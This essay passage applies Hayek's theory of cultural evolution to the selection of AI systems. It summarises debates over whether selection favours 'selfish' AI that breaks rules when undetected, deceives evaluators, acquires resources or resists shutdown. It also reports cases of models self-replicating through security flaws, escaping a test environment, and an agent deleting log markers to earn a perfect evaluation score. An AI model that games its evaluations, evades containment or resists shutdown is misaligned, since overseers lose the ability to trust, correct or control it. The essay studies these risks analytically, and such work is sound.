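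The economist Andy Denis makes roughly this point in *Was Hayek a Panglossian evolutionary theorist?* (2002). He says the real charge was that Hayek assumed the process itself tends to work in people's favor, not that he thought the world perfect. Denis reads the passages that Whitman quotes in their original context. In one, Hayek says that economic analysis must show *how* spontaneous rules promote survival, and Denis observes that he does not propose to ask *whether* they do. Hayek says there that evolved rules should be examined critically because governments have so often interfered with cultural evolution by force. He thus treats the process as sound and attributes the faults to outside interference.

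Denis overstates this a little. He himself quotes a passage in which Hayek says that the spontaneous growth of law can reach an impasse from which it cannot escape by its own forces. But Denis is right that the assumption matters for policy. Waiting may be sensible if a bad rule is the unfinished product of a process that tends to benefit people, but there is much less reason to wait if the process has no such tendency.

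### When survival earns a rule the benefit of the doubt

The fallback is Hayek's presumption in favor of established rules. This does not require evolved rules to be the best possible, or even mostly good. It requires only that survival raise the probability that a rule is good. Call a rule good if the people living under it are better off than they would be under the available alternatives. Then, by the ordinary rules of probability:

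odds that a surviving rule is good = odds before selection × (chance that a good rule survives ÷ chance that a bad rule survives)

Everything depends on the fraction in parentheses. Suppose half of all rules are good to begin with, and a good rule is 1.1 times as likely as a bad one to survive each century. After ten centuries, about 72% of the surviving rules are good. So even a weak connection between survival and welfare adds up over time, which is the best case for respecting very old rules. But if the figure is 0.9 instead of 1.1, only about 26% of the survivors are good, and a rule's age counts against it. If the figure is exactly 1, age tells us nothing. (This assumes that good rules stay good and bad ones stay bad.)

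A rule's survival is evidence that it is good for people only if its selection depends on how people fare under it, including those it disadvantages. Hayek supplied a counterexample. He thought that when case law goes wrong, the most frequent cause is probably that one class has controlled its development. If landlords judge disputes with tenants, a rule that favors landlords can last for centuries, and its survival is evidence only that it suits landlords.

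Selection must also have had a real chance to remove bad rules. In *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual*, the economist Ulrich Witt (1989) accepts much of Hayek's case for modesty about reform but points out that competition is often feeble. A rule that makes most people in a group worse off can survive for hundreds or even thousands of years if rival groups are equally weak. Witt concludes that people need to evaluate rules by reason, partly to avoid the harm of learning through group selection which rules are bad. Steele's point also applies here. Even a rule that passed a severe test long ago has a weaker claim to be good if conditions have changed since.

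If these conditions fail, an old rule still has one advantage over an untried one, which is that people have lived under it without dying out. That is a reason to be cautious about reforms that might be disastrous, but only a weak reason to think the old rule does more good than harm.

People also can't reserve the presumption for rules they already like. Montanye (2024), in *Classical Liberalism's Evolutionary Foundations Reconsidered*, objects that even if Hayek's theory is correct, it does not explain why societies have drifted away from the liberal principles he favored. Many of the taxes and regulations that Hayek disliked have now lasted for generations. If rules earn the benefit of the doubt by lasting, these have begun to earn it too. Hayek could reply that governments imposed them by force, but then he would be judging rules by how they spread, and survival alone would no longer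 be enough to earn the presumption.

How a rule spreads makes a large difference to whether its survival shows that it is good for people. Whitman distinguishes environmental selection, in which a custom affects whether its followers survive and multiply, from psychological selection, in which people take up a custom because it appeals to them. After Europe industrialized, women began having fewer children, although better food and sanitation made it easier to raise more. Environmental selection alone should have favored larger families. The small-family custom spread because people found that it suited them. Harmful customs such as smoking can also spread because people like them, but psychological selection at least gives people's wishes some influence over which customs last.

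Near the end of his discussion of population, Hayek wrote that the closest thing to an objective test of civilization is what people do when they have a choice. He cited the country people who moved to the shanty towns around Cairo and Mexico City, and the peasants who had moved to the slums of Manchester a century earlier.

One rule that could pass this test requires a town's courts to enforce contracts for newcomers on the same terms as for established families. A migrant can then take a job there with some confidence that the employer will have to pay. Suppose otherwise similar towns differ in this rule, people can move freely between them, and the towns with the rule fill up while the others empty. Anyone the rule harms can leave, including the established families, so a town whose rule made most residents worse off would tend to lose them. The rule's survival is then decent evidence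 that it is good for the people who live under it.

The evidence is good only if people's alternatives are still intact. If the families in Sugden's fishing village moved to the town after the fish had gone, an observer would see them choosing trade over fishing, although trade had ruined the fishing. The town may well be their best option by then, but this doesn't show that the spread of trade made them better off.

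The custom of abandoning old people fails the test, even if it helped the groups that practiced it grow. When food is short, leaving the old behind may keep more children alive, so the group grows and the custom spreads. But the people left behind are mostly past having children and can't readily join another group, so what happens to them has almost no effect on whether the custom survives, unless their relatives care enough to give it up. Someone might still argue that the children would otherwise starve, but that defense would depend on how much food there was, not on how long the custom had lasted.

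## Are AI systems under natural selection, and who does the selecting?

An AI system, like a custom, can survive without being good for people. Developers, customers and armies keep some systems and abandon others, so the lineages that remain will have whatever traits led people to keep them. Everyone in the debate below accepts that AI systems can fit the textbook definition of natural selection. They disagree about how much follows from that while people still choose which systems to keep.

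### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970, the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires genes or even living things. Individuals must differ (variation), some kinds must survive and multiply at higher rates than others (differential fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that cause this difference (heredity).

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, started the current debate by arguing in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems meet these three conditions. The systems differ, partly because companies, armies and households want different things from them. People copy and imitate some systems far more than others. New systems resemble successful old ones because developers often modify an earlier version, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs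 and data that worked. The resemblance can be loose, since the Price equation requires only that one generation of systems have something in common with the next.

Hendrycks illustrates this with web browsers. Google's Chrome spread while Microsoft's Internet Explorer became known as slow and insecure. Microsoft released the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and moved to Edge. Edge uses the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread even through a competitor's product.

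The conditions for natural selection are easy to meet, so we learn little about a system from knowing that it meets them. Bacteria, browsers and sheepdogs all do, and they have turned out very differently. To predict what AI will be like, Hendrycks also has to explain which traits make an AI system spread.

### From competing firms to selfish AI

His explanation starts with rivalry between companies and between countries. Companies give work to AI because it is cheaper and faster than employees. At first, a company has someone check the results. After months without a serious mistake, it drops the checks to save money and gives vaguer instructions. For example, it used to describe each advertisement in detail but now just asks for a new campaign. Eventually it gives the AI a bank account, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that hold back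 fall behind their rivals.

Competition also affects which AI systems companies adopt. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it expects to go undetected. It may rarely do so, but it gains when it does, and Hendrycks expects such agents to do better in general. He reasons similarly about deceiving people and acquiring resources. Being hard to switch off also helps a system survive and be copied, because a company is more likely to shut down a system it can easily do without than one it relies on for its daily operations.

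Hendrycks calls such systems "selfish", meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. The lancet liver fluke is selfish in this sense. It makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat them both, and the fluke can then live in the animal's liver. In the last stage of Hendrycks's story, AI systems develop their own successors. Human intentions then matter less and less, and the fastest-changing systems are those that their programmers constrained least.

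Hayek took a rule's success in competition as a reason to trust it, but Hendrycks treats an AI system's success as closer to a reason for suspicion. He criticizes AI researchers who regard the replacement of humans by AI as the next stage of progress, and he notes that evolutionary arms races often leave species no better off than their ancestors.

The weakest step in Hendrycks's argument is the claim that an agent with more options does better. Breaking the law can bring fines and drive away customers, and a company may pay more for an agent whose behavior it can predict. Ruthless agents spread only if the gains from ruthlessness exceed these losses, and Hendrycks gives examples and analogies but no way to calculate whether they do.

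In the April 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that there was no formal model here, even though biology and economics are full of them and Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%. Cowen wanted a model in which people would reproduce and recommend the AI systems that pleased them, as they had when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. People in the model could also use the kinds of contract that economists recommend when an employer can't watch an employee's every move. If AI systems shirked completely, people would stop investing in them and the systems would stop spreading.

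Cowen was right to ask for a model, but his first feature is less reassuring than it sounds, because people can be pleased with things that don't help them. Hendrycks had already pointed out that a system can spread by appearing useful. People who reward a system for answers they believe are true also reward it for repeating their mistakes.

### AI as a domesticated species

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that Hendrycks switches from one meaning of "natural selection" to another. Lewontin's definition covers any process in which some variants outbreed others, even if a farmer chooses which ones breed. But the evidence that natural selection produces selfish creatures comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

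Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who holds that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the clearest Darwinian cases, variations are small and unplanned, and each individual inherits its traits from very few parents. AI engineers, by contrast, take ideas from many earlier systems, including their competitors', and can make large changes at once because they have some idea of what will work. For Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference is that people with foresight choose which systems continue.

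Biologists most often judge whether a species is domesticated by whether humans control its reproduction, and AI meets that test. House cats meet it only partly because most of them choose their own mates. Engineers, by contrast, built GPT-5, and GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Some engineers let programs mutate and compete inside a computer, but they set up the contest and decide what to do with the winner.

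Under domestication, the traits selected depend on what the breeders want. Many dog breeds are meek because people killed or did not breed dogs that attacked humans. These dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do, yet selection has made them the opposite of selfish. But people have also bred dogs to fight, and Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". AI weapons that an army selects for lethality would also count as domesticated.

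Hendrycks could reply that competition forces breeders to choose badly. Boudry and Friederich answer that airlines competed for passengers and flying still became much safer. Passengers cared about safety, regulators imposed standards, and airlines with bad safety records could fail. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had expected competition between suppliers to erode its standards.

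They admit that AI is harder to regulate than either, because it has so many uses and even its developers don't fully understand how it works. Their reply to the second worry is that breeders knew nothing about genes for most of history. But breeders have often produced potatoes that turned out to be poisonous.

The aviation example depends on feedback that AI may not provide, because market pressure improves safety only where customers can recognize harm and care about it. Plane crashes are widely reported, investigators usually find the cause, and passengers can switch airlines. Someone who takes flattering but bad advice from a chatbot may never trace the consequences back to it, and may even recommend the chatbot to friends.

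Boudry and Friederich still agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems dangerous if they went "feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. But those systems would then select for whatever they preferred, which would help people only if their preferences happened to favor people.

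### Breeders and ecosystems

On 20 April 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI* by Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry. According to the abstract, as reprinted by The Living Library, AI is evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which humans decide which systems get copied, from an ecosystem scenario, in which copying depends on success in an open environment. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

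The three authors expect cheating, parasitism and deception in the ecosystem scenario because these arise even in very simple systems. One of their examples is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody scored the programs, yet parasites evolved, and then parasites that lived off other parasites. The authors accept that catastrophe is less likely while humans keep a breeder's control, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes, but they think a system could always escape.

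HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* raises a more original objection to the comparison with farm animals. Farmers select for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect their ability to control the herd. AI developers select for intelligence, and humans control other species largely because humans are more intelligent. Each success in breeding AI could therefore weaken the breeder's control. The article also warns that any imperfect control favors whatever escapes it, just as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

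They also doubt that AI has a breeder in the relevant sense. Anyone can download and modify some models, so users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. A developer may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for holding people's attention, and a criminal for getting past filters.

Boudry responded in May 2026 with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, an article in Quillette. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* gives his full argument, which he then condensed into *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter PNAS published in July.

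He argues that having many breeders is still different from having none. Thousands of farmers, often without thinking much about it, produced medieval crops and dog breeds. If anything, the different aims of the people breeding AI make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. He compares the harm from a company breeding addictive AI to the harm from cigarettes, because both come from people who want profits.

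Boudry also denies that intelligence brings a desire to escape. For decades, programmers have selected chess programs for strength, and the programs are no harder to control than before. He also does not accept that current methods are moving toward an ecosystem. The April paper gives the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Boudry points out that humans chose the tests.

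In *Reply to Boudry* (2 July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that even breeding can go wrong, because people have to judge complex AI systems by their behavior, and behavioral tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or without authorization by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They grant that evolution did not produce this ability, but say the ability makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. Because the stakes are so high, they want regulators to act before the danger is certain.

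Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that this kind of precaution ignores what people lose by forgoing a technology. He also points out that breeders have nearly always judged animals by what they could see. A reader commented under the post that OpenAI models had recently broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That is evidence that AI agents can escape containment, but it would be feral evolution only if the agents had then copied themselves, with variations, beyond human control.

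### Where they disagree

Both sides think blind evolution among AI systems would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects some AI to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, and thinks it would then be very hard to eliminate. But he expects a long contest with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

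So they disagree partly about how close the ecosystem scenario is. For now Boudry has the better case, since copying oneself in an experiment is far from sustaining a population in the wild. But the boundary is vague. In a further letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest asking of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check whether it can start new copies of itself, pass on its memory or code, vary what it passes on, and reach outside resources such as cloud computers, and whether anything selects among the results. A system might have only two or three of these properties, and the words "domesticated" and "feral" don't describe such cases well.

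The other disagreement is over whether human breeders can get systems they would not want if they understood them better. It matters even if no AI ever goes feral, and it is largely about deception. Boudry argues that a moth with misleading wing patterns is deceptive because the patterns help its genes to spread, whereas a language model's future does not depend on whether it fools anyone. He says that what looks like deception is mostly a model continuing the kind of story it finds in its prompt. And when developers do notice such behavior, they train it out, so it reduces a system's fitness.

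The claim that nothing depends on fooling anyone is too strong. If developers keep the versions that testers rate highly, a tendency to mislead testers will spread whenever it raises the ratings. This holds even if the model has no motive and the tendency began as an imitation of human stories. Boudry himself says that the pressure to make AI obedient and helpful has made it annoyingly sycophantic, so domestication has already produced a mild form of the problem.

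Boudry also cites the writer Will Rinehart, who observes that AI models have been scoring better on tests of alignment, meaning how well their behavior matches what people intend. Scores would improve whether the models were becoming more trustworthy or just better at passing tests.

### A model in which humans choose

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) partly answers Cowen's request for a model. It appeared on 11 April 2026, nine days before *Evolvable AI*. In Harris's model, AI systems design their successors, and humans decide how much computing power each one gets. This is a breeder scenario in which AI supplies the variants.

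The model has one central equation:

y_n(t+1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

Here y_n(t) is the amount of program n in generation t, and Q_nm is the probability that a successor designed by program m is program n. Humans can't choose this probability, but they do choose program m's fitness, f_m, which is the computing power that goes to its descendants. The amount of program n in the next generation is the sum of the contributions from every program that might design it.

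Biological mutations are small, and later mutations can roughly undo them. Harris assumes instead that AI systems redesign their successors so thoroughly that no program ever appears twice, so the possibilities form a tree that keeps branching. The assumption is reasonable because the number of programs that fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

In Harris's model, fitness can fall even if humans keep giving more computing power to the better systems, because humans can select only from the variants that arise. If each program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, humans have nothing to choose between and fitness can fall to zero. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that selection of this kind raises fitness, but his theorem applies to a population without mutation.

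A system's long-run success depends on its descendants more than on its own performance. For example, suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Starting from one unit each, A's line has 3 units after one generation and B's has 1, so a test of only the original two programs would favor A. After three generations, A's line still has 3 units, while B's has 4 and keeps doubling. Harris calls a line's long-run growth rate per generation the lineage exponent.

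Harris then proposes a condition, η-locking, under which fitness does rise. Every program must have at least some fixed probability η (eta), greater than zero, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. Good designs then can't disappear. If fitness also has an upper limit, the fittest copies outgrow the rest, and average fitness approaches the highest value that reachable programs attain or come arbitrarily close to. Giving each program some chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself is not enough, because average fitness can then keep rising and falling forever.

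### When deceiving the evaluators pays

High fitness is good for people only if humans give computing power to systems that actually help them. Harris therefore considers a case in which evaluators are partly fooled. A program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real ability and one from deceiving the evaluators. He assumes that the two vary independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, selection pushes both parts to their maximum, because that is where their sum is largest.

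An example with invented numbers illustrates how this might look to the people in charge. Half the systems are capable and earn 2 units of computing power each, and the other half are weak and earn 1. At the start, 1% of each kind also deceive their evaluators, which earns them an extra 0.5 units. Every system makes exact copies of itself in proportion to what it earns.

| Rounds of copying | Share that are capable | Share that are deceptive | Average units earned |
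|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 1.51 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9% | 2.04 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 47% | 2.23 |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 89% | 2.45 |

In the first ten rounds, nearly all the improvement is real. After that, the systems barely become more capable, but their evaluations keep improving because more of the systems are deceptive. Anyone who looked only at the evaluations would think the breeding program was still working.

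Boudry and Friederich say that the argument for deception as a route to selfishness is circular, because an AI system would hide its motives from its breeders only if it were already selfish. Harris's model answers this objection because its programs don't need motives. Some of them just have to happen to mislead evaluators and get more computing power as a result.

In the model, AI systems don't communicate, combine their code or adjust to what humans do, and humans don't learn to spot deception. Boudry's point that developers punish deception when they find it is therefore a fair challenge to the assumption that deception is an advantage. Suppose a system gains 0.5 units by deceiving undetected, as before, but loses 1 if caught. Deceptive systems still do better on average if evaluators catch fewer than a third of them. If evaluators catch more, deception declines overall, but the kinds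 they catch most often decline fastest, so the deception that remains is harder to detect. This is the same problem as with antibiotics, and it arises here even though humans fully control reproduction.

Harris suggests it may help to allocate computing power by objective, automated tests instead of human judgment. Programs would then gain nothing from deceiving people, though they could still gain by exploiting flaws in the tests. He also shows that if a single bad program can cause unlimited harm, the expected outcome can be catastrophic even when average fitness is high and almost every program is close to the best possible. Müller and colleagues similarly warn about rare failures that tests don't catch.

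### Choosing for oneself and choosing for others

Better tests would help breeders see what they now miss, but breeders may also not care about everyone their choices affect. Suppose several lenders are choosing between two AI systems for collecting debts. One sends accurate reminders, and the other has learned to frighten people into paying money they don't owe. The lenders see only that the second collects more. One lender may suspect the reason and stay with the first system, but it then has less to lend than its rivals and gradually loses business to them. After a few years, nearly all the lenders use the second system, and developers base new versions on it.

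Humans decided which system to copy at every step, so Boudry would be right to call the system domesticated. Hendrycks would also be right that competition favored a system that spreads at other people's expense. Nobody planned the overall result, any more than medieval farmers planned the history of wheat, so it is undesigned in Hayek's sense. The debtors bear most of the harm but don't choose which system the lenders use, so the system's success is no evidence that it is good for them.

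## What changes when selection runs at machine speed?

In the debt-collection example, the frightening system took a few years to reach nearly all the lenders. That would give debtors time to complain and a court time to order refunds, while some lenders still used the honest system and could serve as a comparison. If the frightening system had reached every lender within a month, the complaints and refund orders would have come too late, and no lenders would have been left for comparison. Selection runs at machine speed when variation and copying happen faster than people can notice, judge and correct the results. Selection between human groups has been far slower, and seems to need centuries to spread a single rule.

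None of the premises in Hayek's argument concerns speed. But a round of copying tests a rule only if the rule's consequences arrive in time to affect who gets copied. A follower of Hayek might welcome faster selection, expecting it to test more rules, but it may not if copying happens before those consequences appear.

### Copies that fail together

In 2011, the legal scholar Thomas Brennan and the financial economist Andrew Lo published a model of selection in which a behavior can succeed for a long time and then wipe out everything that has it. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the model to AI agents. A lineage consists of many copies of one agent. In each generation, every copy either completes its task or obeys a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. For example, an assistant might send a document as asked, or withhold it because the recipient isn't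 authorized to see it. The environment rewards one of these choices, the same one for every copy. Copies that made the rewarded choice leave m copies each, and the others leave none.

Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations, and m is 2. If every copy does the task, the lineage doubles each generation until the first exception, when it dies out. On average, this happens in the fifth generation. If only a share f of the copies do the task, the lineage grows by a factor of 2f in most generations and 2(1 − f) in the exceptional ones. Because these factors multiply over time, long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms:

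growth rate = ln m + 0.8 ln f + 0.2 ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f is 0.8, so the best split matches how often the environment rewards each choice.

| Share of copies doing the task | Usual generation | Exceptional generation | Long-run growth per generation | Chance that a copy makes the rewarded choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | × 2 | × 0 | dies out | 80% |
| 90% | × 1.8 | × 0.2 | 16% | 74% |
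| 80% | × 1.6 | × 0.4 | 21% | 68% |
| 50% | × 1 | × 1 | 0% | 50% |

A single copy does best by always doing the task, but a lineage whose copies all do so eventually dies out because they share the same risk. If each copy faced the risk independently, about 80% of an all-task lineage would succeed in every generation, and always doing the task would be best for the lineage too. If the copies share the risk only half the time, the best split is 88% doing the task and 12% not.

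A track record can be misleading here. There is a 41% chance that the first four generations contain no exception. In that case, the all-task lineage grows to 16 times its original size and the 80/20 lineage to only about 6.6 times, so someone who copied the more successful one would pick the lineage that the next exception will destroy. Copying faster does not help if exceptions depend on elapsed time rather than the number of generations. For example, if banks copy a lending program every day for three years without a recession, it goes through about a thousand rounds of copying, none of which tests how it lends in a recession.

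Fast selection can also remove the protection. Developers often train and test agents in a sandbox, an artificial environment where an automatic scorer may check only whether the agent completed its task. As Brennan and colleagues show, the all-task lineage outgrows every other lineage there, so the sandbox eliminates the copies that would have survived the first exception outside it. In the model, the exception destroys only the lineage, but banks or hospitals that had come to depend on the lineage would be in trouble too.

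### Selection, learning and search

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use the same model to ask how quickly a population adjusts when the environment changes for good. They measure how badly adapted it is by the growth it loses compared with the best possible behavior:

loss = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Here p is how often the environment rewards an action, and f is the share of copies that take it. The loss is zero only when f equals p. At the start, a few copies already behave in a way that suits the new environment, and the rest behave the old way.

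Under Darwinian adaptation, each lineage keeps its behavior, and the population improves only because the better-adapted lineage outgrows the other. Under Lamarckian adaptation, the badly adapted lineage also learns. In each generation, it closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its behavior and the best behavior, and its copies inherit the improvement. Under agent-directed adaptation, the agent also searches before it learns. It generates several variants of itself, deciding how many to try, and an evaluator picks the best one.

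In Lo and Zhao's main example, the environment used to reward an action 40% of the time and now rewards it 60% of the time. One copy in 10,000 already has the right behavior, learning closes 10% of the gap per generation, and a variant can close at most half the gap. Cutting the loss by 99% takes about 145 generations under Darwinian adaptation, 22 under Lamarckian adaptation, and 6.2 under agent-directed adaptation with one variant, or 3.9 with ten.

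Darwinian adaptation is slow mainly because the right behavior starts out rare. In the model, making it ten times rarer adds roughly 28 generations. If no copy has the behavior at the start, selection can't produce it, because the model leaves out mutation.

Agent-directed adaptation is always faster than Lamarckian adaptation, because search speeds up learning. Lamarckian adaptation is faster than Darwinian only if the fraction of the gap that learning closes each generation exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), where Δ is the growth advantage of the well-adapted lineage. In the example, Δ is about 0.081, so learning has to close more than 7.8% of the gap each generation, and 10% is enough. If it closed only 1%, Lamarckian adaptation would need 223 generations and would be slower than Darwinian.

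Hayek's account of cultural evolution is mostly Darwinian in this sense, while the trial and error behind Steele's bicycle is closer to Lamarckian. Self-modifying programs like the Darwin Gödel Machine are early cases of agent-directed adaptation. They adapt quickly because they select variants before their consequences are known. Something therefore has to decide in advance which variant counts as better, but Hayek's argument was supposed to work without such judgments.

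Sometimes AI-driven selection has an excellent test to rely on. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. The agents found the solution in 88 hours and spent another 17 putting it into a form that a proof-checking program could verify. Such a program rejects a false proof, however persuasive it is. Few of the things people want from firms, schools or courts can be checked this reliably.

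### Searching faster for the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator that is wrong. Search and learning then move the agent toward the evaluator's target, so it improves steadily by the evaluator's measure, while the environment still rewards something else. They prove that the agent approaches the wrong target exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one, and that trying more variants only gets it there sooner.

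Suppose the environment rewards an action 80% of the time, but the evaluator's target is 60%. Once the agent reaches the target, its loss is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.09

in natural-log growth per generation. That means it falls behind a correctly adapted lineage by about 9% each generation, and after 25 generations it is about a tenth of the size it could have been. The loss stays at 0.09 however fast the search was.

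It is worse if the agent started out close to the right behavior. In the example below, 90% of the copies take the action at first, and that share passes the correct figure of 80% as it falls toward 60%. The slow version closes 10% of the distance to 60% each generation, and the fast version closes half.

| Generation | Slow: share taking the action | Slow: loss | Fast: share taking the action | Fast: loss |
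|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 87% | 0.02 | 75% | 0.01 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.00 | 62% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.02 | 60% | 0.09 |
| 30 | 61% | 0.08 | 60% | 0.09 |

Both versions end with nearly the same behavior, but the slow one spends several generations near the best behavior and then gets worse gradually. Someone who tracked real results as well as the evaluator's scores would have time to stop it. The fast version has already passed the best behavior after one generation.

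Something similar happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiments. The evaluation used markers in an agent's logs to detect whether the agent had made up the results of tools it had not used. One descendant got a perfect score by deleting the markers.

The theorem's third part is more favorable to Hayek. Selection in the real environment still acts on real results, so a lineage that kept the right behavior eventually outgrows the misguided one, even though no evaluator has noticed the mistake. How long this takes depends on the size of the error. The population's loss eventually halves about every 4 generations with a target of 60%, but only about every 290 with a target of 78%, because the misguided lineage is then barely at a disadvantage.

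The correction also requires that some copies with the right behavior survive. The model guarantees this by assuming that the well-adapted lineage never changes its behavior or disappears. Outside the model, a practice that spreads quickly may replace every alternative before its faults show. The "right" behavior in the model is also only the one that leads to growth in its environment, which need not be good for people.

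### Copying before the harm shows

Suppose one of 100 hospitals lets an AI system make the routine decisions its junior doctors used to learn from. The hospital saves money immediately. Five years later, it finds that it has too few experienced doctors to cope when the system makes a mistake. By then, other hospitals have noticed the savings and copied the practice.

If the number of adopters doubles every year, 32 of the 100 hospitals have the practice when the first one gets into trouble. The other 68 still train doctors the old way, so people can compare the two groups and see what went wrong. Half of the 32 have only just adopted the practice and can drop it easily.

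If the number of hospitals with the practice doubles every month, all 100 have it in about seven months. For more than four years everything seems fine. Then the first hospital runs short of experienced doctors, and within seven months so do all the others. No unaffected hospital is left to provide a comparison that would show the AI system is to blame, or to supply doctors who could train a new generation.

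The problem in this example comes from copying that is fast relative to the delay before the harm appears, even though nothing moves too fast for a person to follow. Going from one hospital to 100 takes about 6.6 doublings, so the practice reaches every hospital before the first failure if its doubling time is less than about nine months. Having more groups helps surprisingly little, since with 10,000 hospitals the limit only falls to about four and a half months.

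During those first five years, the practice's fitness depends entirely on the savings. A harmful version will spread as fast as a harmless one that saves the same amount, so we can't tell from the practice's survival whether it is harmful. Yet it has beaten every rival, so on a simple reading of Hayek we should give it the benefit of the doubt.

Rapid variation is also a problem because, as Steele stressed, selection depends on accurate copying. If the developer updates the hospital system every month, it goes through about 60 versions before the harm appears. The shortage of doctors is the combined effect of discarded versions, so it is weak evidence about the current one. A practice can therefore be common for years without any version being used long enough for its effects to be known.

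### Does faster selection also remove bad rules faster?

A defender of Hayek could answer that faster selection also corrects mistakes faster, and sometimes this is right. Suppose a delivery company installs new routing software that sends its drivers down closed roads. Parcels arrive late within hours, and the company restores the old version the same day. People learn more from a fast trial than from a slow debate in cases like this, where the harm appears at once and falls on the company that chose the software, and the old version is still available.

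The economist Joshua Gans formalizes this reply in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He assumes that people discover harm by using a technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3 per period, for a net loss of 2. In a single period it isn't worth using, because the expected damage of 1.2 exceeds the benefit. But if everyone adopts it and can abandon it after the first period, a harmful system causes that loss only once, and the expected result is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = +0.4. If nobody can abandon it, the loss occurs twice, and the expected result is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4. With these numbers, even a partial trial isn't worthwhile when adoption is permanent.

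Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion. In their model, evidence of harm emerges over time regardless of how many industries use the technology, and some industries may be unable to stop using it once they adopt it. Gradual adoption is best because each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's power, a faster-improving technology should usually spread more slowly. Waiting sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie in the future, while the damage from getting stuck with a harmful technology keeps growing. They also find that firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage, and the lenders who chose the frightening debt collector bore only part of theirs.

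The two models differ mainly in how people learn of harm, and each fits a different kind of harm. Some harms are rare. If the hospital system has a fault with a 2% chance of striking a given hospital each year, a single adopter will take 50 years on average to discover it, while 100 adopters will see the first case after about six months. Faster copying therefore reveals rare faults sooner, as Gans says. Other harms are delayed, like the shortage of experienced doctors, which takes five years to appear whether one hospital adopts the system or a hundred do. In that case, faster copying adds victims without providing an earlier warning.

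Having many hospitals speeds up selection against rare harms only if the hospitals fail independently. If all 100 run the same model and its fault strikes them together, they amount to one trial instead of 100. The average wait for a failure goes back to 50 years, and then every hospital fails on the same day. Selection removes the bad rule, but also everyone who followed it, as happens with the copies in the all-task lineage.

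The reply also fails when harm is irreversible, because finding the fault is not enough to end the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to withdraw chatbots even after it is clear that the chatbots harm learning. Gans, who is generally more favorable to rapid adoption, worries that by the time a design's harms emerge, developers will have concentrated on it for so long that switching to a safer one is impractical.

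Faster selection removes bad rules faster when the harm appears soon after adoption, affects whoever decides whether to keep the rule, and can be reversed, and when failures are separate enough that some groups escape them. A routing error meets all of these conditions. People most need inherited wisdom when the damage is slow or hard to trace, and those cases tend to meet few of them.

### Trading faster than human reactions

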